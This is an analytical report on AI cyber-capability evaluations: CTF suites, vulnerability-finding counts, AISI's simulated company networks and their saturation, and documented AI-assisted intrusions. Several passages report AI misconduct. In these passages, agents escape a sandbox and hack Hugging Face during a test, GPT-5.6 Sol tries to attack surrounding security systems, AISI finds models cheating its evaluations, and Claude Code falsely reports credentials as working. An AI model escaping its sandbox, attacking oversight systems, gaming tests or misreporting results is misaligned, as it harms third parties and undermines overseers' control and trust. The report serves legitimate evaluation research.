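By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but only 97 had confirmed patches, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The share was higher for findings of high or critical severity, with 75 of 530 patched, according to a report reproduced by longform.social. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

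Progress was still slow five months into the project, when VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's ledger. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and 0.8% had been fixed. The counts imply a total of about 26,000 findings. Developers had fixed 202 of them, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

The other findings may still be real. People have to confirm each one, report it and design a fix, and Anthropic said in May that this work had replaced discovery as the limit on progress. But until someone has checked a finding, it is weaker evidence than a flag or a working exploit. The headline count of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities is therefore a poor measure of how much better Mythos Preview is than its predecessors.

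### Scoring without an answer key

A CTF author knows that a challenge has a solution, but a current product may have no flaw that the model can reach. Testers using such a product can therefore confirm a success but can't fully explain a failure. They also can't calculate the highest achievable score, so they may not notice when the test is saturated. For example, a model that solved 60% of FrontierCyber might have solved every task that could be solved.

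If testers give credit for whatever a model finds, they have to decide how much each finding should count. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the model searches a project for vulnerabilities and earns points for severe flaws, working demonstrations and well-written reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, scored lower than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because the specialised model sometimes wrote shorter reports, which has little to do with how well it finds flaws.

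Even tests that use known flaws can be hard to grade. OpenAI also uses SEC-Bench Pro, a set of 183 past vulnerabilities in browser JavaScript engines, and found that the public grader often couldn't establish which flaw had caused a crash, which artificially limited scores. OpenAI added a second model to investigate the cause. This probably improves accuracy, but scores now depend partly on that model's judgment.

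Researchers who find a zero-day have a duty to warn the software's maintainers. They usually keep the details private until a patch is ready or, as with CyberGym, until 90 days have passed. During that time, other researchers can't check the result. Once the details are public, they can, but later models may learn the answer from them, and the challenge would then no longer test whether a model can find the flaw itself.

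Patches can also make a challenge that was possible in June impossible by September, so Irregular freezes the software versions and rules in what it calls a snapshot. Newly published vulnerabilities can still make an old snapshot easier, so Irregular compares models only if it runs them on the same snapshot at the same time. To show progress over a year, it would have to keep rerunning old models, whereas anyone can compare a Cybench score from 2024 with one from 2026.

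The tests can also put other people's systems at risk. OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test in July 2026 and used at least three zero-days, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Tests on real software are expensive to prepare and run. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours of skilled work to prepare each of CVE-Bench's 40 applications. Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run on ExploitBench, or about $25,000 for three runs at each of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per case on ExploitGym, or roughly $31,000 for a single attempt at the whole suite. By comparison, Kassianik and colleagues spent about 36 cents per attempt when GPT-5.5 nearly completed Cybench, or around $14 for one pass through its challenges.

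## Simulated networks that must be taken over from start to finish

A working exploit often gives an attacker control of only one machine, while the data the attacker wants may be on another, behind more logins and other barriers. A cyber range simulates a whole network to test whether a model can get from the first machine to the data without human help.

### Building and scoring a range

AISI built a range called The Last Ones to simulate an attack on a small company. It has about 20 machines, or hosts, in four separate parts of a network. According to AISI, experts arranged the vulnerabilities into a chain of 32 steps that the attacker follows in sequence, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. AISI's charts also mark milestones in the chain.

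The model starts with access to the network, so The Last Ones doesn't test whether it could get in from outside. The range has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI usually gives each of the strongest models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Testers can report how many steps a model completes on average or how often it finishes the whole attack. Models with the same average can finish at very different rates. In a 32-step attack, a model that always stops after step 16 averages 16 steps. So does a model that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the other half, but only the second could take over a network.

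Steps also differ in how long they would take a human expert. In the original study of The Last Ones, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps, out of 14 hours for the whole attack (43%). On these figures, the first 22 steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. These estimates are rough, since AISI's later posts put the human time for the whole range at 20 hours.

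### Why skill at single steps may not carry over

Suppose a model has the same probability p of completing each step, gets one try at each, and has to complete n steps in a row. If the steps are independent,

chance of finishing = pⁿ

The table applies this to an attack with 32 steps.

| Reliability on each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 97% | 38% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

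Small gains near the top of a test of the separate steps can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a full attack. A model that scored 97% on such a test would finish 38% of its full attacks, while one that scored 98.5% would finish 62%.

In real runs, a model that fails a step can usually try again. If each independent try has a 90% chance of success and the model gets two tries at every step, its chance of completing each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing them all rises from 3% to 72%. It may also find a route around a step it can't do.

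Retries don't help with a step the model can't do. A model that always completes 31 of the steps and never the other one also has an average reliability of 97%, but it will never finish unless it finds a way around that step. Steps aren't fully independent either, since a model may miss something early on that it needs later.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones fit this second pattern better than the formula. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that the model completed 22 steps in its best run, 11 in its worst and 15.6 on average. Under the formula, a model would need to be about 95% reliable on each step to average 15.6. About two-fifths of its runs would then end before it had completed 11 steps, and about a fifth would reach the end, but no Opus 4.6 run did either. Opus 4.6 probably found the early steps easy and then met a few that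 it could rarely get past before its tokens ran out.

*RangeFactory* (2026) covers many more networks. Its software joins separate vulnerable systems into ranges, then checks each range by carrying out the attack from start to finish. RangeBench, the test built with this software, has 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. Among runs that broke into the first system, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the path.

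The ranges where models failed could all be completed, because a person or program had already carried out each attack. But the later systems may have been harder to break into than the first one, even on their own. To measure the effect of chaining alone, testers would have to compare a model's success on each system in isolation with its success on the same system partway through an attack.

### The Last Ones

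In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to AISI. The table shows AISI's results with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Average steps | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |

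Few of Mythos Preview's runs ended near its average of 22 steps. Its three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten runs, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than a typical Opus 4.6 run. Most of its lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from the three complete runs.

Ten runs are too few to measure completion rates precisely. The rise from three completed runs to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If both versions were equally good and completed nine of their twenty runs in total, a split at least that uneven would happen about 37% of the time. The later version also succeeded on a second range, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

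It is also hard to tell why a model stops. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan on track. Testers could distinguish between these causes by starting fresh runs at the step where the model stopped. If it then completed the step easily, the length of the attack was probably the problem.

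Bowley argued in April that using Mythos Preview would not save an attacker money compared with hiring a human expert. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, so an operator would need three or four runs for each completed attack, which Bowley estimated would cost $2,900 to $3,500. An expert working for 14 hours at British rates would cost $1,750 to $2,625. This was a useful objection to treating one success as a reliable ability, but its numbers were uncertain. AISI later estimated that the expert would need 20 hours, which would raise the cost to about $2,500 to $3,800, and Bowley assumed that the expert would succeed on the first attempt.

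The comparison was also out of date within a month. If runs with the later version of Mythos Preview cost the same, a success rate of six in ten would halve the cost of a completed attack, to between $1,450 and $1,750.

According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the whole range by July 2026. That month, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A completed run therefore needs the same scrutiny as a captured flag, since a model may have reached the end through a fault in the test.

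### Cooling Tower

AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but it was harder for models than The Last Ones. In the original study, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third.

The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish. AISI found that it got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an ordinary office network, so its failure is little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

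In May 2026, AISI reported that the later version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, the first time any model had done so. The same version finished The Last Ones in 60% of runs. If every step has the same, independent chance of success, these results imply a reliability of 98% per step on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, but only 84% on Cooling Tower, which has seven. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to how hard a range is, because its builders decide how much work counts as one step.

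### Zero Energy

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both have a planned route, which helps the model. AISI left this out of Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim is to test whether a model can find and exploit a path through a network where none was deliberately planted.

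AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. The designers used threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might break in and designing the network to prevent it.

According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network's corporate, management and research sections each have their own forest in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection, software that detects and blocks malicious activity on individual machines, runs automatically.

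The model started on a separate Linux machine connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section. To prove it had done so, it had to recover a protected form of the main administrator's password, which served the same purpose as a flag in a CTF challenge. AISI gave the model the objective but no advice about how to reach it.

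| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than AISI allows for a single run on The Last Ones.

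Several headlines gave the time as five hours, which was roughly the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Some coverage also compared the model's five hours with five months for people, but Thesis9 notes that the people spent those months building the network, not attacking it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that it can beat this network. We can be 95% confident that its success rate there is above about 78%. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed on others with similar defences.

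To get in, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They combined what they learned on different systems, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by recognising each planted flaw and applying a known technique, much as in a CTF challenge.

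AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' hacking ability. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer".

### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results don't show what someone could do with the public versions (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026, introduction). OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and that the company then launched it with tighter restrictions on higher-risk help.

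The range's endpoint protection could block an action automatically, but no security team or AI system was there to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or change passwords. The median run lasted more than 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days for GPT-6 Astra, long enough for a real security team to respond if it had noticed the attack. The test therefore can't show whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access.

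A misconfigured router gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They could disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from assumed compromise, as though the attacker already had a foothold in the network.

This mistake weakens the claim that the models could have broken in from outside, but it affects comparisons less. The Last Ones also begins after an attacker has gained access. GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access, so that access can't by itself explain why the Astra models succeeded.

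The mistake also shows that, without a planned route, testers will sometimes find it hard to decide whether a model has broken into the network as designed or exploited a mistake in the simulation. In The Last Ones, a tester can compare a run with the intended steps and see where the model took a shortcut. In Zero Energy, any route to the objective counts, and real networks have misconfigured routers too. AISI has good reason to discount this route, since it came from an error in building the range and not from the design it meant to test.

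Some of the defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. Zorz doesn't report how much either of these helped the models.

Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and runs entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and security. It has no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that large organisations accumulate. Its small size gives the model less to search and keep track of, but also fewer possible ways in. In a real network, for example, an employee who reuses a password might be an easier target than anything in Zero Energy.

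AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model might improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, but it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI also can't measure Sol's partial progress by counting completed steps, as it could on The Last Ones, because nobody planned a route through this range.

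### Irregular's scenarios and OpenAI's tests

Irregular's CyScenarioBench provides independent evidence on long attacks. In each of its ten scenarios, the model must carry out a whole operation, including planning, adapting and recovering when something fails. Irregular reported an average success rate of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If Irregular gave each scenario equal weight, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at those nine, and most of its failures were on scenarios it solved on other attempts. A CTF score based on the best of several attempts would hide this inconsistency, which matters to an attacker who may get only one chance.

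GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case for comparing kinds of test, because several testers ran it on both separate challenges and long attacks.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol's result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's harder CTF set | Solve separate puzzles | 96.7% |
| AISI's expert tier | Solve separate expert-level tasks | 95.0% |
| Irregular's network attack challenges | Complete short, well-defined attacks | 94–98% |
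| The Last Ones | Follow a planted 32-step route | Nearly completed |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a whole operation | 27% |
| Zero Energy | Find its own route through a hardened network | Never solved |

The results in the upper half of the table are a poor guide to those in the lower half. Longer attacks explain only part of the difference, because Sol nearly finished The Last Ones. The larger obstacle was probably the combination of stronger defences and no planted route. Zero Energy has both, so its results can't show which one stopped Sol. AISI could find out by planting a route in a copy of Zero Energy and leaving its defences unchanged.

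The gap between models also depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra led Sol by six percentage points on Irregular's separate network challenges, 32 points on CyScenarioBench and 100 points on Zero Energy. Judged on the network challenges alone, the two models would have seemed almost equally capable.

OpenAI's published tests are less useful for this comparison because the six hacking tests it listed for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 included no cyber range. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" risk if, among other things, it can automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. For that threshold, OpenAI used its CTF collection and CVE-Bench, the test on web applications. It already treated the model as High, so it didn't need a range to reach that decision, but outsiders have to rely on AISI and Irregular for evidence about whole attacks.

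The closest equivalent in OpenAI's list is VulnLMP, in which a model spends days looking for vulnerabilities in widely used software and trying to exploit them. It tests long-term research rather than movement through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws and gained some control over programs, but it never completed a full attack on its own. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads to pursue further. If Sol has the same weakness when attacking networks, that could help explain why it did well when someone had planted a route and failed when it had to choose its own.

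### Ranges that filled up within months

In the original study of The Last Ones, which covered models released up to February 2026, no run got past step 22. A model first finished the range in April, and the best models were nearly completing it by July. On Cooling Tower, models went from completing about one step in seven to a 30% completion rate by May.

Zero Energy had an even shorter useful life. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run. AISI had designed the range to stay difficult for some time, but models beat it the first time AISI used it. The scores show that the Astra models are much better than Sol at this kind of attack, but results of 0% and 100% can't show how much better. Only time and cost distinguish the two Astra models, with GPT-6.2 Astra taking about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

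The step-reliability formula helps explain why ranges can saturate suddenly. A model that is 90% reliable on each of 32 steps rarely finishes, so testers see almost no successes while its skills improve. Completion rises steeply once reliability reaches the high nineties. Testers can notice the improvement earlier by tracking the average number of steps completed, but only on a range with a planned route.

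Ranges are also slow to build compared with how quickly models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would double while AISI was building a range like Zero Energy. A range that is only slightly too hard for models when work begins may be too easy by the time it is ready.

Automation could speed up the building of ranges. RangeFactory can produce hundreds of them, so testers could use a fresh set for each new model. But it joins known vulnerabilities into planned chains, which makes its ranges more like The Last Ones than Zero Energy. They may help testers compare weaker models or study why long attacks fail, but they may not be hard enough to test the strongest models.

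AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy, which would give the first direct comparison between developers on a hardened range. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it, so testers can measure breaking in separately from moving around inside. The router mistake prevented this in the first tests.

The biggest gap in these ranges is the lack of active defenders. In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish the most capable models, and it planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy added automated endpoint protection but nobody to respond to incidents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes AI defenders that change the network during an attack, and measures their effect by running the same attacker with and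 without them.

A range with defenders would be harder to saturate, because testers could strengthen the defenders as attackers improved. It would also be harder to score consistently, because an attacker's result would depend on the defender's skill. Testers would have to use the same defender for every model they compared, or measure the defenders' ability as well.

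## How far challenge scores predict operational hacking

CTF scores rank models by hacking ability fairly well until the scores approach the ceiling. They are much worse at predicting when models will gain harder abilities, and they provide little evidence about how much damage a model could do to an organisation that actively defends itself.

### Ranking models

Few models have been tested on a hard CTF suite, real software and a cyber range at about the same time. The table compares four that have, or nearly have, using results from AISI and the original ExploitGym study.

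| Model | AISI's expert CTF tier | ExploitGym: exploits built (of 898) | The Last Ones: runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 54 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 157 | 3 of 10 (later version: 6 of 10) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 120 | 3 of 10 |

These models rank in almost the same order on the expert tier and ExploitGym. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 switch places, and their expert-tier scores were too close to separate. The rank correlation between the two tests is 0.8, but this is weak evidence with only four models, because two random orderings would agree at least this well one time in six.

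The size of the gaps between models is much less consistent across the tests. GPT-5.4 scored less than four points above Opus 4.7 on the expert tier but built nearly eight times as many exploits.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored close together on Irregular's short Atomic Challenges but far apart on harder tests. By a rough estimate from Irregular's figures, Astra's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 3.5 times Sol's on FrontierCyber, which uses real products, and 3.9 times Sol's on CyScenarioBench, which simulates whole operations. The gap was therefore similar on two very different tests. The Atomic Challenges couldn't measure it in the two areas where Astra scored 100%.

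Evasion is an exception. Astra was a much better hacker than Sol overall but was not noticeably better at avoiding detection, and a single ranking would not show this.

### General ability as a common cause

CTF scores could correlate with realistic tests because better models do better at everything. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how strong this effect might be. The study tested 19 models on 300 servers, each running one service with a known vulnerability and one or three services without any. Given only a server's address, the model had to gain control within a limit such as 40 steps or 40 minutes. A server counted as compromised if any of three attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%.

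Luo and colleagues then compared these rates with the scores that 14 of the models had on LiveBench, a test of general abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and coding. The correlation was 0.886 on the simpler servers and 0.830 on the others. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 0.67 to 0.96, but the relationship is clearly strong.

Suppose scores on a CTF suite also had a correlation of 0.886 with general ability, and had nothing else in common with success on the servers. The two would still correlate with each other at

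0.886 × 0.886 ≈ 0.78

A correlation of 0.78 between scores on a CTF suite and a realistic test could reflect general ability rather than hacking skill in particular. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare models of similar general ability and check whether those with higher CTF scores also did better on the realistic test.

According to The Decoder, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, almost any hard test should rank models reasonably well by hacking ability. The ranking could be wrong for a model trained heavily on CTF challenges, because its score would rise without the general improvement that usually accompanies a higher score.

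A high correlation is also easier to get when the models differ widely. Luo and colleagues included some from 2024 that compromised few servers, and the correlation would probably be lower among the best models alone. Taking over one server with a known flaw also appears to be a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a whole operation. Gemini 3 Pro compromised slightly more servers than Claude Opus 4.5, which came second, but it scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, according to Epoch AI's compilation.

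### Forecasting harder abilities

Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench in February 2026 but failed to finish The Last Ones in any of ten runs. The table shows how long it took a model to finish each of AISI's two company networks, measured to the month the first successful model became available.

| Milestone | First model | Available | Months after Cybench saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench saturated | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – |
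| The Last Ones finished | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2 |
| Zero Energy solved | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 7 |

These lags depend on which dates are used. Under a more lenient rule, Opus 4.5 may already have saturated Cybench in November 2025, which would make the lags five and ten months. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November. Counting from February to those test dates gives a lag of nine months.

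Whichever dates are used, the lags come from a single sequence of events, and they also depend on how hard AISI happened to make its ranges. A forecaster who saw Opus 4.6's perfect Cybench score in February could not have used it to predict whether The Last Ones would remain unsolved for two months or twenty.

A model can finish a cyber range before it saturates the hardest CTF challenges. Mythos Preview was still failing about three in ten attempts at AISI's expert tier when it first finished the range The Last Ones, so saturation of that tier would have come too late to serve as a warning.

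A forecast based on time horizons would also have been too late, though time horizons seem better suited to forecasting. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, and that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the range The Last Ones. That is 75 times as long as 16 minutes, or about 6.2 doublings, so the trend reaches 20 hours in early 2028, but Mythos Preview finished the range in April 2026.

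Part of this error comes from comparing different success rates. The trend uses an 80% success rate, but Mythos Preview finished only three of its first ten runs. If a model's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 30% horizon of about two and a half hours. With that adjustment, the trend reaches 20 hours in November 2026, which is still seven months too late.

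The token budget probably explains much of the remaining error, since AISI allowed up to 40 times as many tokens on the range. Mythos Preview was also above the trend on the separate tasks. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and this example supports that warning.

Low capture-the-flag scores are more useful than high ones, because a model that fails most beginner challenges is very unlikely to take over a network by itself. But this reassurance may not last long once scores begin to rise.

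### What the puzzles leave out

Unlike a CTF solver, an operational attacker has to choose an organisation, find a way in, and decide which systems or data are worth reaching. A description of the flaw alone can greatly increase an AI's success rate. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions and 7% without them.

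Newer models need less help. In the study by Luo and colleagues, success fell only slightly when the number of secure services on a server rose from one to three. But the researchers chose the targets, and every server had a flaw that would give the attacker control.

Breaking into an organisation often takes less technical skill than solving a hard CTF challenge. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a team of human experts attack two critical infrastructure organisations in an authorised exercise. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the team entered one through a web application with default passwords, then sent deceptive emails from an internal address. A CTF score doesn't measure how well a model can deceive staff. It may also overstate the skill a hacker needs, because many organisations have weaknesses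 that are easy to exploit.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Once inside, an attacker has to deal with defenders, whose quality varies widely. CISA's team used the same methods against two organisations at the same time. At one, staff disconnected the first affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, because staff missed the real alarms among thousands of false ones. The team read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

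Yet the red team eventually gained control of the central Windows system for accounts and permissions at both organisations, as The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) also reports. A quick response contained the first intrusion but didn't stop a persistent team of experts. The exercise doesn't show whether an AI model would have recovered as well as they did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, so defenders as quick as those who contained the first intrusion would have had many chances to interrupt it.

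Some contests include live opponents. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20–40% in attack-and-defence games, where they had to protect their own services while attacking others. The opponents explain only part of this drop, because the games also require models to apply their knowledge rather than answer questions. The match between model and scaffold also changed results by a factor of up to 2.6. Because the models are more than a year old, the scores are better evidence that attack-and-defence is a separate skill than of what models can do now.

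### The cost of a mistake

Unlike a wrong move in a CTF challenge, a failed attack on a company may alert someone. Suppose each try at a step succeeds with probability p, leads a defender to end the attack with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. If the attacker keeps trying, then

chance of succeeding before a defender ends the attack = p / (p + d)

In a CTF challenge, a failed try doesn't end the attack, so a model with a 10% chance per try will eventually succeed if its budget is large enough. If each try also has a 5% chance of ending the attack, such as through detection, the model's chance of success falls to 67%. With the same skill, it has only a 13% chance of completing an attack with five such steps, yet a test with unlimited tries would give it full marks.

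The calculation shows why a solve rate from repeated attempts can't by itself predict success on a monitored network. Testers would also need to know how much detectable activity the model generates and how quickly the defenders respond. The calculation is simplified, since real defenders don't react with a fixed probability and a good attacker would choose quieter methods after nearly being caught.

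Sperisen and colleagues at RAND conclude that future tests should include active defenders, although these tests would cost more to build. They also point out that AI may be making defenders better, which a test of attack alone can't measure.

### Why puzzles can also understate ability

CTF scores can also understate a model's hacking ability if the token budget is small or the model refuses tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Cybench. A determined attacker might pay for longer runs or use an open-weight model without safeguards.

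A model may score higher with a larger token budget, which is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety. This matters less once a suite is saturated, because a larger budget can't raise a score that is already at the maximum. The tests also lack defenders, so a model that solves more puzzles with more tokens may still get caught in a real attack.

Realistic tests can understate ability in a different way. If a model misses the vulnerable part of a website, a test of the whole attack won't show whether it could have exploited the flaw. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) therefore proposes giving agents correct information about the target and scoring exploitation separately. The researchers built 70 web test systems and compared five agents on 50 of the vulnerabilities.

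An attacker could choose the victim and find a promising system, then ask the model only to write the exploit. For that kind of attack, a CTF score or an exploit-building test may be a better guide than a cyber range that the model has to complete alone. Zorz notes that AISI's Zero Energy tests did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

An attacker can also choose among many targets, whereas a CTF player has to solve the challenge they are given. Suppose a model can break into only 1% of organisations. An attacker who uses it against 300 organisations has a 95% chance of getting into at least one, if the results are independent. A low success rate could therefore still do serious harm, especially if each attempt is cheap. The same rate would be much less worrying for a single well-defended organisation that an attacker specifically wanted to enter.

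### Tests closer to real work

In late 2025, a Stanford-led team compared several AI agents with ten professional penetration testers, who break into systems with permission to find their weaknesses. All of them searched a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Agents with existing scaffolds did worse than most of the professionals. ARTEMIS also made more false reports than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

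This is stronger evidence than a CTF score because nobody had planted the flaws and the agents had to decide where to look. It also supports the view that a weak scaffold can hide a model's ability. But the university had authorised the search, so the study measured how well the agents could find weaknesses more than whether they could complete an attack against people trying to stop it.

The test of 19 models on 300 servers has more targets, but it is less realistic than readers might assume from its size. Luo and colleagues built ten servers around each of 30 known vulnerabilities, so the results depend on a fairly small set of flaws. The models also had Metasploit, a standard tool with ready-made exploits. One vulnerability became public after Gemini 3 Pro's training data ended, but the model still exploited it because it found a suitable exploit in Metasploit.

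Using a ready-made exploit would be a shortcut in many CTF challenges but is normal in real attacks. The success rates are therefore useful evidence about neglected servers with old flaws. Luo and colleagues caution that a harmful attack would usually have to continue beyond the first server and might meet active defences. They also found that the strongest models failed mainly because of poor tools or poor use of them, rather than limits in their reasoning, so a better scaffold might have raised the scores.

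Companies that use models on their own software report large gains. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. The company has a commercial interest in security products, and an authorised search of its own software is easier than an attack on someone else's. Still, its report suggests that models can save skilled people a lot of time even when the models don't work alone.

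### Documented intrusions

AI models were useful in real attacks before they had saturated Cybench. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. The model sometimes presented login details as working when they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, averaged only 60% per attempt on Cybench.

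Attackers didn't need a model with a perfect score, because they could check its claims, choose the targets and ignore its failures. The case is evidence that a model with a middling CTF score can be useful in real operations, although it doesn't show what the model would have achieved on its own.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting ExploitGym. No malicious user was involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later test based on the incident, in which the model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the simulations without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, so the risk of an unauthorised attack depends on a model's behaviour as well as its skill.

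Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But the agents had compromised a real organisation, and no score on an isolated challenge could have established that they were able to do so.

Criminal use has been slower to appear in the overall figures. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected attacks to rise, but officials had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements can be true if AI was being used in more attacks without yet causing a similar rise in the total number.

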